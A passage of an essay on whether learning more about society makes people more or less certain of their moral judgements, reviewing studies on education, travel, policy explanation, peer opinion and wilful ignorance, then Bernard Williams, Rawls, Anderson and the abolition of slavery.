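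| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics, bachelor's degree | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics, graduate study | −0.24 | +0.10 (could be chance) |
| Business and agriculture, bachelor's degree | −0.14 | +0.08 (could be chance) |
| Business and agriculture, graduate study | −0.18 | +0.19 |

Graduates were less likely to accept relativism, and those who had studied the humanities, arts or social sciences were also more likely to think that morals should change with the times. These opinions are compatible, since someone may think that slavery was always wrong and that people were right to change their minds about it. Broćić and Miles similarly suggest that these students may believe that society's morals must change to put right old injustices, and that what they have learned is the real moral truth.

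The differences are small. If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of −0.19 would mean that the average humanities graduate was more relativist than about 42% of people without a college education, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Religion made a smaller difference, with actively religious young people scoring about 0.11 lower on relativism than those who were not religious.

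Broćić and Miles describe the graduates they studied as having gained moral certainty, but the survey question doesn't quite measure this. A student who comes to believe that there are definite rights and wrongs may be less sure than before about what they are, and nobody asked the participants how confident they were about particular issues such as abortion or taxes. The results are good evidence that American universities in those years did not turn students into relativists, but weaker evidence that students left more confident in their particular moral judgments.

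It is also hard to know how much of the difference university caused. The survey asked the same people the same questions three times, so Broćić and Miles could check how each person's answers changed. When they relied only on these changes, studying the humanities, arts or social sciences still reduced agreement with relativism, but studying science or engineering did not. The table's figures for scientists therefore depend on comparing different people, who may have differed before they enrolled. Broćić and Miles consider a causal interpretation credible but provisional. They also point out that the last answers date from 2012–13, and that some scholars think moral attitudes on American campuses changed sharply after that.

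Perry and Kohlberg might reply that the survey interviews were too far apart to detect a temporary crisis. A student could have become a relativist at nineteen and recovered by the next interview. That is possible, but people with some college education and no degree, many of whom were presumably still studying when they answered, were no more relativist than people with no college education.

Broćić and Miles suggest that university may make people less relativist because students adopt their teachers' moral outlook and believe that experts support it. Students might also hear fewer objections to that outlook, since the share of American professors who described themselves as conservative fell from 28% in 1969 to 12% in 2013. Another possibility is that universities prepare students for the professional classes, whose members tend to be sure of themselves whatever they studied. The survey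 could not test these explanations.

Evidence from one Canadian university gives some support to the first. About half of some 230 students said university had changed their beliefs about right and wrong at least somewhat. Students who had heard their instructors make more left-wing claims about social justice also scored higher on a scale of left-wing authoritarianism, which includes intolerance of conservative views. This link became weaker and less certain after allowing for students' friends and online reading. The students also filled in the scale only once, so their scores can't show whose views had changed.

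Students working toward a degree learn facts about society, but they are also taught values, make new friends and gain the prospect of a better job. The American survey can't separate these influences, so it doesn't show what effect learning the facts alone would have had.

### Travellers and relativism

Travel may work differently, since it shows people other moralities without a lecturer to say which is best. Lu, Quoidbach and colleagues (2017) found in *The Dark Side of Going Abroad* that people who had visited more countries were more relativist. They asked 199 Americans how many foreign countries they had visited and how many months they had spent abroad, and had them rate statements such as "Moral rules are relative rather than absolute" on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, ratings were 0.06 points higher for each additional country, or about 0.6 points higher for ten. Time spent abroad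 made no difference once the researchers controlled for the number of countries. They found the same pattern among 202 business students, whose ratings were 0.11 points higher for each additional country they had lived in.

Lu and colleagues argue that someone who sees many moral codes concludes that morality in general is relative, whereas someone who spends years in one foreign country learns only one more code. However, people with relativist views may simply be keener to visit many countries.

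To get round this problem, the researchers ran an experiment with 117 people who had all visited at least two foreign countries. They chose some at random to spend five minutes writing about a trip through several countries, and asked the rest to write about a long stay in one. The first group gave more relativist answers afterwards. They also cheated more on a puzzle that paid 50 cents for each correct answer, claiming an average of 1.8 more answers than they had found, compared with 0.4 in the other group. This shows that thinking about several countries can briefly change what people say about morality, but not that visiting the countries had changed their beliefs.

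Lu and colleagues followed one group of French-speaking high-school students who went abroad on exchange programmes. Before leaving, 30% of them claimed to have got past an anagram that had no solution. After six months abroad 46% did so, and after a year 48%. The researchers didn't measure relativism in these students. They also had no comparison group who stayed at home, so the students may have cheated more because they were older or had seen the test before.

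One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, has faced accusations since 2023 of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Paper #52*, two of her colleagues on the travel research said she had been involved in collecting the data for Study 2, and two said they didn't know. Jackson Lu, the lead author, wrote in September 2023 that Gino "might have collected data for Study 2" and that other authors had conducted the remaining seven studies. In Study 2, students recalled their time abroad and then had a chance to cheat. Lu and colleagues measured relativism only in Studies 6, 7 and 8, so the finding about relativism doesn't depend on the Study 2 data.

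The philosopher Nick Byrd also objects, in *3 Obstacles For Research About Cheating & Morality*, that some people may lie about having travelled to qualify for a paid study, and that people who lie to get in will probably cheat once they are there. This could create a false link between travel and cheating in a survey. It is a less convincing explanation of the writing experiment, because random assignment should have spread any liars across both groups.

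Byrd's doubts about the relativism questions are more serious. Lu and colleagues adapted six statements from a 1980 questionnaire but did not list them all. The original includes the claim that whether a lie is moral depends on the circumstances. A universalist, who thinks there is a single true morality, can agree with this because she may believe that lying to save a life is right everywhere and lying to steal is wrong everywhere. Other statements could mean only that people's moral opinions differ from place to place. The well-travelled Americans may therefore have been reporting differences they had noticed in customs rather than a loss of confidence in their own moral judgements.

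### Trying to explain how a policy works

The reader of reports became less sure of a ban on child labour when she found out how complicated its effects might be. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues studied something similar in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). Psychologists had already found that people think they understand everyday objects such as toilets and combination locks until someone asks them to explain how the objects work. Fernbach and colleagues suspected that people also overestimate how well they understand policies, and that their strong opinions rest partly on this mistake.

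In one study, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, including a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. They then explained in detail how two of the policies worked and rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants' opinions became more moderate too. The researchers measured how far each opinion was from the neutral point on a seven-point scale, so the most extreme opinions scored 3. Among those who had given their opinions at the start, the average distance fell from 1.41 to 1.28. People whose sense of understanding had dropped more also tended to feel less certain of their position afterwards. But the researchers didn't measure certainty before participants explained the policies, so we can't tell how much certainty anyone lost.

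In a second experiment with 112 people, some explained how the policies worked and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing them. Explaining made people's views more moderate, but listing reasons did not. Fernbach and colleagues thought that someone who lists reasons can pick the ones that suit her, or can appeal to a value without knowing how the policy works. Someone who has to explain a carbon market step by step soon gets stuck. In a third experiment, explaining a policy also made people give less money to groups campaigning on it.

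Other researchers then failed to get the same result. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. They had published their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Participants again felt they understood the policies less after trying to explain them, but their positions were as extreme as before. Listing reasons strengthened people's opinions, as the researchers had expected from earlier studies.

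In 2022 Steven Sloman, one of the original researchers, and Marc-Lluís Vives proposed a limit to the effect. They found that explaining a policy moderated people's opinions when they based those opinions mainly on its consequences, but not when they based them on values they refused to trade against anything else. This is plausible, because someone who supports a ban on child labor because she thinks it will get children out of factories has a reason to hesitate when she finds that she can't explain how, but someone who believes that hiring a child is wrong whatever the consequences can remain just as sure without that explanation.

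A study from Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, *Ahlaki Olan ve Olmayan Konularda Açıklayıcı Derinlik Illüzyonu* (roughly, "The illusion of explanatory depth on moral and non-moral issues"), tested whether explaining an issue moderates people's opinions more on non-moral issues than on moral ones. The researcher expected that it would, but found no such difference.

Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that people who set out their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions, the opposite of the original result. They studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong after a period of serious political conflict, and chose more controversial policies than Fernbach and colleagues had. Explaining a policy in the middle of a bitter dispute may feel more like defending one's side. FORRT's replication database entry,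 *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists both this study and Crawford and Ruscio's as failures to replicate the original.

The larger samples deserve more weight than the original ones, so trying to explain a policy probably doesn't usually make people more moderate. The effect may exist for opinions that depend on consequences, but it was small even when Fernbach and colleagues first found it. In the American experiments, people consistently felt they understood a policy less after trying to explain it, but they can evidently realize this and still keep their opinion.

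Sometimes that is reasonable, as with the person who objects to hiring children whatever the consequences. But the reader of reports supported a ban partly because she expected it to reduce child labour. If she tried to explain how it would do so, found that she had never thought about wages or inspectors, and still supported the ban as strongly as before, she would be making a mistake.

These experiments were also very short. Oktar and colleagues observe in the journal *Cognition* that psychologists have often concluded that deliberation has little effect on moral judgements after giving people only minutes or hours to deliberate. Someone who spends a month reading about poor households notices a gap in her knowledge and also fills some of it, and what she learns may favour the ban or count against it.

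### Learning what other people think

People can also become more or less sure by learning how others judge the same case. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) draws on 135 dilemmas from a popular online forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One person had not told a partner about being a millionaire. The researchers collected 54,827 of the forum users' verdicts on these dilemmas and used software to classify how certain each comment sounded.

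Chen and colleagues then asked 2,159 people to judge two dilemmas each and to say how confident they were. Some participants then saw what share of forum users agreed and disagreed with them, some saw how many commenters on each side sounded certain, and some saw both. A control group did an unrelated task instead. Everyone then judged each dilemma again. The researchers counted a judgement as weaker if the person had changed her verdict or become less confident in it, and as stronger if she had kept her verdict and become more confident.

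| What participants saw | Judgements that became weaker | Judgements that became stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How many people were on each side | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The last column leaves out people who had already chosen the highest level of confidence, since they couldn't go any higher, so its percentages can't be compared directly with those in the previous column. About 55% of first answers were at that highest level, even though participants had only just read about the quarrels, which were between strangers.

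Seeing other people's verdicts made some participants less sure and others more sure, depending mostly on whether they were in the minority or the majority. Among those who saw only how opinion was divided, 27.3% of people in the minority weakened their judgement, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority. If other people's verdicts are evidence about right and wrong, people in the minority should be more likely to weaken their judgement, as they were here.

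The size of the changes is harder to assess. The conciliatory view seems to call for larger changes than the study found, since nearly three quarters of those in the minority did not weaken their judgement at all. But they may not have considered anonymous forum users as likely to be right as themselves. One participant wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions." The confidence scale also had only four levels, so it would have missed a fall from, say, 80% sure to 75%.

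When participants saw only how certain each side was, certainty among their allies made them less likely to weaken their judgement, and certainty among their opponents made them more likely to. When they could also see how many people were on each side, they still weakened their judgements less when their allies were certain, but their opponents' certainty no longer had a clear effect. If the two sides are equally reliable, there is no good reason to treat their certainty differently. Chen and colleagues point out that doing so could help a minority hold on to a correct opinion under pressure, but could equally protect a mistaken one. They had no independent way of telling which verdicts were correct, so they can't say whether people's judgements got better.

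They also found that people who scored higher on intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong, were more likely both to weaken their judgements and to strengthen them. Such humility seems to make people more responsive to what others think, which sometimes increases their confidence.

### When doubt is convenient

Uncertainty can also be useful to someone who would prefer not to have an obligation. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) describes a game that the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang designed in 2007 to study this. A participant can take $6 or $5. Her choice also decides whether another person gets $1 or $5, but she doesn't know which option gives the other person more. Taking $6 may leave the other person with only $1, or it may be better for both of them. She can find out for free by clicking a button.

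Good's theorem implies that someone who wanted to make the best choice for both people had nothing to lose by clicking to look. Yet 44% of participants chose without looking. Those who then took the $6 could tell themselves they might not have harmed anyone.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined the results of many experiments of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. In these experiments, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. People made the generous choice 15.6 percentage points less often when they could remain ignorant than when the experimenters told them the consequences.

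That second figure is important because selfish people might decline to look because they don't care. They would have taken the larger sum anyway, so their ignorance would not have changed overall generosity. For generosity to fall, some people must have been willing to choose generously when they knew the consequences, but not when they could avoid knowing them. In *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, their Scientific American article about the work, the researchers report that people who chose to look were seven points more likely to be generous than people who were told without asking. Some people evidently want the information because they want to do the right thing.

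Some participants may have stayed ignorant because they didn't notice the button or didn't bother to click it, rather than because they wanted an excuse. Grossman and Hua think that such inattention could account for a sizeable share of the ignorance. In the 14 studies for which they had figures, the proportion who didn't look ranged from 16% to 73%. In one experiment, that proportion fell sharply when participants had to choose actively between looking and not looking, and fell further when the information appeared unless they declined it. Experiments in Norway and experiments with donations have sometimes found no sign of people using ignorance as an excuse. Using ignorance this way is common, but it depends a great deal on the situation.

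People can use uncertainty as an excuse even when they can't remove it. Christine Exley showed this in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016). Her participants chose between certain and risky payments to themselves or a charity. When a choice involved only their own money or only the charity's, they treated risk in much the same way. When they had to choose between themselves and the charity, they became more reluctant to accept a risk that the charity would get nothing, and less bothered by a risk to their own payment. A general dislike of risk can't explain this, because the same risk put them off more when it gave them a reason to keep the money. Grossman and Hua also cite later work by Exley and Judd Kessler, who found that people make self-serving mistakes when a decision is confusing.

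All these experiments concern doubt about facts, such as what another person will receive or whether a charity will get its money, so they don't show that people exaggerate their doubts about moral principles in the same way. But much of the doubt about social policy is factual, especially when the policy is complicated. The foreign buyer who never asked to see the factory roof in Bangladesh was in a similar position to the participants who didn't click the button, but finding out could have cost him much more than a dollar.

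People have trouble detecting this in themselves because a convenient doubt can also be correct. Weakly enforced bans really can push children into work, and the evidence for that is just as good even if it suits people who like cheap clothes. Exley compared how people treated the same uncertainty when it favoured them and when it didn't, which suggests a way to check. A shopper who becomes unsure about a ban after reading the Indian research can ask whether an equally small effect from an equally uncertain study would have persuaded her to pay twice as much for her shirts.

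## Can reflection destroy moral knowledge, and which judgements survive it?

The studies of students and travellers measured what people said about morality and how sure they were. But people can also stop making a certain kind of moral judgement without deciding that their earlier judgements were false. Two hundred years ago, many English families cared deeply about whether a young woman was chaste. Most of their descendants never ask, and many would feel awkward using the word. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams (1985) argued that thinking harder about how they live can cause people to lose a concept like this, and moral knowledge with it. If he was right, learning about society can leave people knowing less about morality even when everything they learn is true.

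### What an unreflective society can know

Williams started with what he called thick concepts, such as cowardice, brutality and gratitude, which describe and evaluate at the same time. Calling a soldier a coward criticises him, but it also describes him, and the description is false if he faced the danger and stayed at his post. Thin concepts, such as good and right, evaluate a thing without describing it in much detail.

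R. M. Hare and others thought one could split any thick concept into a neutral description and an expression of approval or disapproval. Williams doubted that there is always a neutral description that picks out the same cases. Hilary Putnam (1992), in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, uses the word "cruel" to illustrate the difficulty. Someone who had studied how people use the word, without entering into why they care about cruelty, could predict that they would apply it to torture, but she would be baffled when they called an apparent kindness a subtle form of cruelty.

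Williams then imagined a "hypertraditional" society, whose members all use the same thick concepts and never ask whether they should. He called the concept F and didn't specify it further. Suppose, for example, that everyone in a village praises children who are "dutiful", meaning that they work hard for their parents and don't complain. The villagers would certainly call Sabeena dutiful, who at thirteen was supporting her family by working in a garment factory. None of them has ever wondered whether dutifulness is a good thing to want from a child.

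If what the villagers say about Sabeena can be true at all, they know that she is dutiful. On the account Williams used, knowledge is a true belief that isn't true by accident. Someone who looks at a die and sees a six knows that it is a six, partly because she would have believed it was a four if it had landed on four. The villagers meet this condition too, because they would stop calling Sabeena dutiful if they found out that she was hiding her wages from her parents.

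One reason to doubt that a judgement like "she is dutiful" can be true is that an outsider who would never use the word "dutiful" seems unable to agree with it. Williams answered with the example of a school where only members may call a certain building "Weeds". A visitor can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but he can recognise that it's true when a pupil says it.

A harder objection to answer is that the villagers' whole way of talking is a mistake, like talk of magic. A person who says that a spell killed a cow makes a false claim about causes, however carefully she follows her neighbours' rules for identifying spells. Similarly, when the villagers call Sabeena dutiful, they may be claiming that children ought to work for their parents, which could also be false. Williams thought that whether they have knowledge depends on how we understand moral life. If they are trying to discover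 truths about value that hold for everyone, their judgements have implications they have never examined, and they probably don't know what they think they know. If their concepts are just part of the way of life they grew up in, they have taken no position on questions that never occurred to them, and they can know that Sabeena is dutiful. On this view, oddly, the villagers have moral knowledge only if morality is less objective than many philosophers hope.

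### How they could lose it

Now suppose the villagers learn that children elsewhere stay at school until they are sixteen, and that nobody there thinks worse of them. Some villagers begin to ask whether they should praise a girl for working seven days a week. They stop using the word "dutiful", and their children never pick it up. Although they haven't found out that Sabeena was hiding her wages, they can't sincerely call her dutiful any more, because that would mean praising her for something they no longer want children to do.

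Williams concluded that "reflection can destroy knowledge" from three claims. People in an unreflective society can have moral knowledge. Reflection tends to unsettle the thick concepts in which they express it. And the very general questions people then turn to, about what is right or good, don't lead to new knowledge that could replace the old. Williams called his conclusion un-Socratic because Socrates believed that nobody knows anything without reflecting on it. He meant that people lose the ability to form the beliefs, not that true judgements become false or that people discover they never knew. He later gave chastity as an example of a concept that modern societies had abandoned or drifted away from.

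To support the third claim, Williams contrasted ethics with science. If chemists everywhere come to agree about oxygen, the best explanation may be that they have found out what oxygen is like. If the villagers agree about who is dutiful, a full explanation also has to cover why they use that concept at all, including their history, their upbringing and how they make a living. People need to live in some society, but it doesn't have to be one that cares about dutifulness. Williams accepted that everyone might one day agree about ethics, but denied that this would be because they had all detected the same ethical facts. He also had some sympathy for a limited kind of relativism.

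Learning how colour vision works gives nobody a reason to stop calling grass green, even though other creatures might not see it that way. This is because the explanation shows that eyesight is a reliable guide to the physical world. An explanation of the villagers' concept shows how it helps them find their way around their social world, but not whether that world is a good one to live in, which is what they have begun to ask.

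Putnam is suspicious of the contrast between ethics and science. He points out that the laws of economics use notions, such as supply and demand, that nobody can define in the language of physics. But Alan Thomas (2024) explains in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* that Williams never thought physics contained all knowledge, or that its concepts were enough to explain how people do science. Williams's argument depends only on the narrower claim that the discovery of facts can explain agreement in science in a way that it can't in ethics.

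### Confidence instead of certainty

Williams thought there was no way back to an unreflective life, since people can't decide to forget questions they have already asked. He compared the attempt to a parent who finds that having children has disrupted her life and tries to get her old life back by killing them. He was almost as scornful of liberals who take pride in being unsure. He thought both sides assumed that moral conviction has to be a form of certainty. Other philosophers thought conviction was a matter of decision, but someone who is uncertain about ethics is then uncertain what to decide. A conviction also has to feel as if it came to the person who holds it, and it won't if she knows she simply chose it.

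Williams proposed confidence instead, which he considered mainly a social state. People can hold to their values without proof if their upbringing, their institutions and public discussion support them. He thought psychology and social science, not philosophy, had to work out how to bring this about. He also thought confidence was only one good among others, and that a society would lose too much if it suppressed argument to get it.

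On this view, the reader of reports can go on condemning cruelty to child workers without first proving that everyone must care about cruelty. But a society can be confident about almost anything. Jamaican planters grew up with slavery, their laws supported it and their neighbours approved of it. Williams partly answered this objection when discussing how past societies had justified their hierarchies. He recommended asking whether people accepted a justification of power only because of the power it was supposed to justify. If so, their acceptance does not support the justification.

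### Moore's defence

In *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, the philosopher A. W. Moore (2003) partly defends Williams's claim, which he had earlier rejected. He begins with harmless cases of reflection destroying knowledge. A juggler who thinks about what he is doing may no longer know how to go on. A flustered exam candidate who wonders why she is about to write "Early Gothic" may no longer know that it is right. They might keep their knowledge while reflecting, or get it back. Williams's claim is stronger, because he thought that people who lose a thick concept through reflection can't recover the knowledge while they keep reflecting.

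Moore finds a powerful objection to Williams's claim that reflection can destroy moral knowledge in Williams's own book on Descartes, which holds that knowledge is of a world that exists independently of our knowledge of it. Suppose the villagers know that Sabeena is dutiful, and a teacher from the city, who would never call her that, knows that her employer is exploiting her. Someone must then be able to explain how both are knowledge of the same world. Giving that explanation takes reflection, so it seems that the villagers' knowledge must be able to survive reflection to count as knowledge.

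Moore replies that a person can recognise knowledge without sharing it. The school slang is a poor model for this, because the visitor can say in other words where Robertson is, so Moore prefers an example about time. In 1960 people knew that no one had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it and explain how, but we can't truthfully say it ourselves. We can say that no one had walked on the moon before 1969, but that isn't quite what they knew, since their knowledge wasn't about 1969. Similarly, someone who no longer shares the village's outlook can see that the villagers knew something about Sabeena, although she can't assert it herself.

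This explains how someone can recognise knowledge that they cannot share. It doesn't explain why people can't return to an old outlook, just as they can't return to 1960, and Moore is much more sceptical about that part of Williams's view. He suggests that people often abandon a concept after finding that a belief behind it was false. If they used the concept to draw a distinction between people that they thought matched a genetic difference, and then learn that there is no such difference, the distinction will look arbitrary to them. It is hard to see how they could regain enough confidence to draw it again. Mathematicians can still use Euclid's concepts, even though physical space turned out not to be Euclidean, because using them doesn't commit anyone to acting in a particular way, whereas calling a child dutiful commits the speaker to praising her.

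### Did they know anything in the first place?

The genetic example also suggests the objection that if a concept depended on a false belief, perhaps the people who used it never had knowledge, just as nobody ever knew which of their neighbours were witches. Moore would answer that concepts can't be true or false, and that only the beliefs that gave the concept its point were false. This seems right if calling Sabeena "dutiful" means only that she works hard for her parents without complaining, because that is true of her.

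Reflection does not seem to destroy moral knowledge when the false belief is part of what people are saying. A slave owner who called a man "insolent" for looking him in the eye was describing something that had happened, but he was also saying that the man had shown him less respect than he owed. If the man owed him no such respect, the statement was false, and an abolitionist who stopped using the word in this way lost no knowledge. So reflection can take away knowledge in some cases and expose a mistake in others, depending on how much people were claiming when they made the original judgement.

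People can know something without being able to defend their judgement. They can know what number a die shows without being able to defend their eyesight, and a child who sees some boys set fire to a cat knows that they are being cruel, even if she couldn't explain why anyone should care about cruelty. A follower of Socrates would therefore set the standard too high in saying that the villagers never knew anything about dutifulness because they couldn't have defended their judgements if questioned.

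Thomas describes the dispute between Williams and David Wiggins that the burning cat comes from. According to Wiggins, the only thing to think about what the boys did is that it was cruel. Williams agreed that this is true for anyone who uses the concept of cruelty, but said nothing in the situation could make a person adopt the concept if she didn't already have it. Thomas, who believes in moral knowledge, thinks all societies may share enough concepts to make sense of their disagreements. He also asks why gradual changes in a few concepts should leave people trying to justify their entire outlook from outside it. Williams doubted that anyone could show a common core exists, and Thomas judges Williams's own case "not proven". The comparative studies give Thomas some support, since people in most societies approve of courage and of helping their families, but such broad categories can hide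 a lot of disagreement.

In *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge*, Pryor (2009) defends Williams's claims that people have this kind of knowledge and can lose it through reflection. He argues that people who ask whether a thick concept is the best one to use can't answer yes without begging the question, and that their confidence may fade once they notice this.

That can't be the whole explanation, because it applies to "cruel" as much as to "chaste". Nobody can defend the concept of cruelty without assuming that suffering matters, yet people who study cruelty seldom stop using the word. Many people who valued chastity relied on beliefs about God's commands or women's nature, which they or their children later came to doubt. Learning about cruelty, by contrast, mostly confirms that its victims suffer, which may be why people keep using the word.

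### Judgements more certain than the arguments against them

Williams thought a few beliefs were sure to survive reflection, such as the belief that one needs a special reason to kill someone. He considered them too vague to form a body of ethical knowledge, but he didn't think they needed a theory to support them. In his commentary on Williams's book, Moore quotes Williams's remark that "You can't kill that, it's a child" is more convincing as a reason than anything one could say to back it up.

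John Rawls gave such judgements a bigger role. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he wrote that people are confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and he called these convictions "provisional fixed points" that any account of justice has to fit. He later added the rejection of slavery. These convictions are provisional because people should adjust their principles and particular judgements until the two agree, and any judgement might have to change. Rawls contrasted them with opinions about how to distribute wealth and authority, where people are much less sure and a theory could help.

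Probability theory shows why a fixed point can withstand a good argument. Suppose the reader's credence that slavery is wrong is 0.999. Someone then gives her an argument with three premises, and she has a credence of 0.9 in each. If they are independent, her credence that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. She then realises that if they are all true, slavery isn't wrong. She has to rule out the possibility that the premises are true and slavery is wrong as well, and share her confidence among the possibilities that remain. If she had thought the premises had no bearing on slavery, her new credence that it is wrong should be:

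(0.271 × 0.999) ÷ (1 − 0.729 × 0.999) = 0.996

The table compares this with a similar argument against a ban on child labour, which she is only 80% sure is right.

| Judgement | Credence before | Credence after | Credence in all three premises before | Credence in all three premises after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery is wrong | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.003 |
| The ban is right | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

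She has learned that at least one premise of the argument about slavery is almost certainly false, even if she can't say which. The argument about the ban is just as plausible, and it should leave her close to undecided.

But the same calculation would protect the belief of a slave owner who was 99.9% sure that slavery was permissible. In 1974 Peter Singer made a similar complaint about Rawls's method. He suspected that many of our moral judgements come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive. If so, people's confidence in these judgements is a poor reason to make a theory fit them.

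Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau tried to give fixed points a firmer basis in *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014). They argued that some moral claims are conceptual truths, meaning that the concepts involved guarantee their truth. Their examples include the claims that it is wrong, other things being equal, to slaughter a fellow person for recreation or to humiliate others simply for pleasure. In their view, a set of rules that left out such claims wouldn't be a morality at all. Daan Evers and Bart Streumer objected in 2016 that this suggests that philosophers who think no moral claim is true don't understand moral concepts, when they seem to understand them perfectly well.

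Even if Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, the judgement that slavery is wrong needs support beyond their examples, because a slave owner could have accepted them all. He could have said that his slaves were not fellow persons in the full sense, or that he whipped them to make them work, not for pleasure.

People who accepted slavery were not always sure that it was just. Aristotle defended it, but reported that some people considered it unjust because it rested on force. Williams argued in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that most ancient Greeks saw slavery as necessary and didn't think of it as either just or unjust. But many American planters in 1850 sincerely believed that slavery was right, so some fixed points have been false. Rawls partly answered this problem by telling people to set aside judgements they make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain, as the planters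 did.

### What Britain learned from ending slavery

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has developed this idea into an account of moral progress. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she explains that her subject is what people owe each other. She thinks we can investigate this somewhat as scientists investigate nature, by removing sources of bias and trying out ways of living. In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, she argued that we can recognise progress by how people came to change their minds. If they changed them because something corrected a bias, that is a reason to trust the new view.

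Powerful people are especially likely to be biased because they can usually ignore complaints about them. Anderson doubts that moral argument alone can correct this, and she stresses the role of protest and of demands from the people whom the powerful have wronged. The British campaign against slavery involved both. Olaudah Equiano, who had been a slave, published his life story in 1789. In 1792, campaigners sent the House of Commons 519 petitions against the slave trade, which Parliament banned in 1807. Tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica revolted at the end of 1831, and in 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire.

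In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher found that Britain's slave colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade. He was arguing against some historians' view that Britain gave up the trade because it was no longer profitable, in which case the change would be little evidence of what people had learned. If Drescher is right, Britain acted against its economic interest, which makes it less likely that its new opinion was just another convenient one.

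Drescher's *The Mighty Experiment* (2002) describes how emancipation also tested some predictions. Defenders of slavery warned that freed people would refuse to work and might turn on their former masters. Many abolitionists promised that free workers would produce more than slaves had. The bloodshed did not come, but Jamaica's sugar output roughly halved within a few years of full freedom in 1838, as many freed people left the plantations or worked fewer hours on them. By the test many abolitionists had proposed, emancipation in Jamaica had failed. Yet Britain did not bring slavery back, and hardly anyone now thinks the fall in sugar production shows that it should have. People could learn from this, among other things, that sugar output was the wrong way to judge whether slavery should end.

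Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, looks at similar experiments in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. She argues that biases are more likely to come to light when everyone affected can help design an experiment and interpret its results. By fighting over the terms on which they would work, freed people helped shape what others understood by freedom. A planter who counted only barrels of sugar, for example, would have considered a mother idle when she used her freedom to look after her own children.

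No experiment can prove that a person's freedom matters more than sugar, but Britain's experience could remove the excuses for slavery. The more people found out about the slave ships, the plantations and the lives of free people afterwards, the weaker the case for slavery became. The reader of reports, by contrast, found reasons on both sides as she learned more about banning child labour. But abolition also raised questions that people found much harder. Parliament paid the slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. Someone who was certain that slavery was wrong could still have been unsure whether to vote for that bargain if she thought it was the only way to end slavery soon.

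### If past societies were wrong, what about ours?

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Evan Williams argues from history that our own society is probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing it. According to Linch's *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)* (2019), the wrong must be as serious as slavery or unjust killing, it must happen on a large scale, and much of society must share responsibility for it. The argument also assumes that moral truth is objective, or close to it.

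Evan Williams's first argument is inductive. Most societies have had serious moral blind spots, and we are in much the same position as they were, so we probably have some too. Feeling that we have made progress doesn't mean we have none. Williams points out that the Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they still owned slaves and crucified people.

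His second argument is that a society can go badly wrong in many ways. Suppose the reader can think of twenty common practices that might be moral disasters, such as how we treat animals, prisoners or future generations, and she is 95% sure that each one is not. If these judgements are independent, her credence that she is right about all twenty should be 0.95^20, or about 0.36. So although she is confident about each practice, she should think it about 64% likely that at least one is a disaster.

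The figure would be lower if the mistakes tended to go together, for example because several of the practices are wrong only if animals matter as much as people. Our position may also differ somewhat from the Romans', which would weaken the inductive argument. Many people whom earlier societies ignored can now vote, publish and go to court. That should make some kinds of mistake rarer, though it doesn't help animals, people not yet born, or foreign workers who make our clothes and can't vote in our elections.

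Neither argument gives us a reason to doubt that slavery was wrong. The inductive argument depends on that judgement, since we can count slavery among Rome's mistakes only if we are confident that it was one. The arguments also give us no reason to lower our confidence in every verdict by the same amount. Evan Williams concludes that looking for our moral mistakes is an urgent priority, and that we should save resources and stay flexible so that we can change course quickly once we find one.

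### What makes a judgement last

The history of slavery suggests which kinds of moral judgement survive reflection. People who thought slavery was acceptable usually relied on claims that became less credible as others checked them, such as that the slaves were contented or couldn't look after themselves. They also profited from their opinion and seldom listened to the people they had enslaved. The judgement that slavery is wrong depends mainly on facts that become clearer with more evidence, such as the violence and the separation of families. It also doesn't require predicting what will happen in fifty years or working out exactly how much one good is worth in terms of another.

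These are signs that a judgement will withstand more knowledge, but they don't guarantee that it is true. A society could check its facts and listen to everyone and still be wrong about something nobody had thought to question. The signs are most useful for comparing judgements that feel equally certain. A person who eats meat may feel equally sure that factory farming is acceptable and that slavery was wrong. But she benefits from the first opinion, the animals can't argue with her, and she may be avoiding films about how they live. She therefore has much more reason to expect her opinion of factory farming to change if she learns more than her opinion of slavery.

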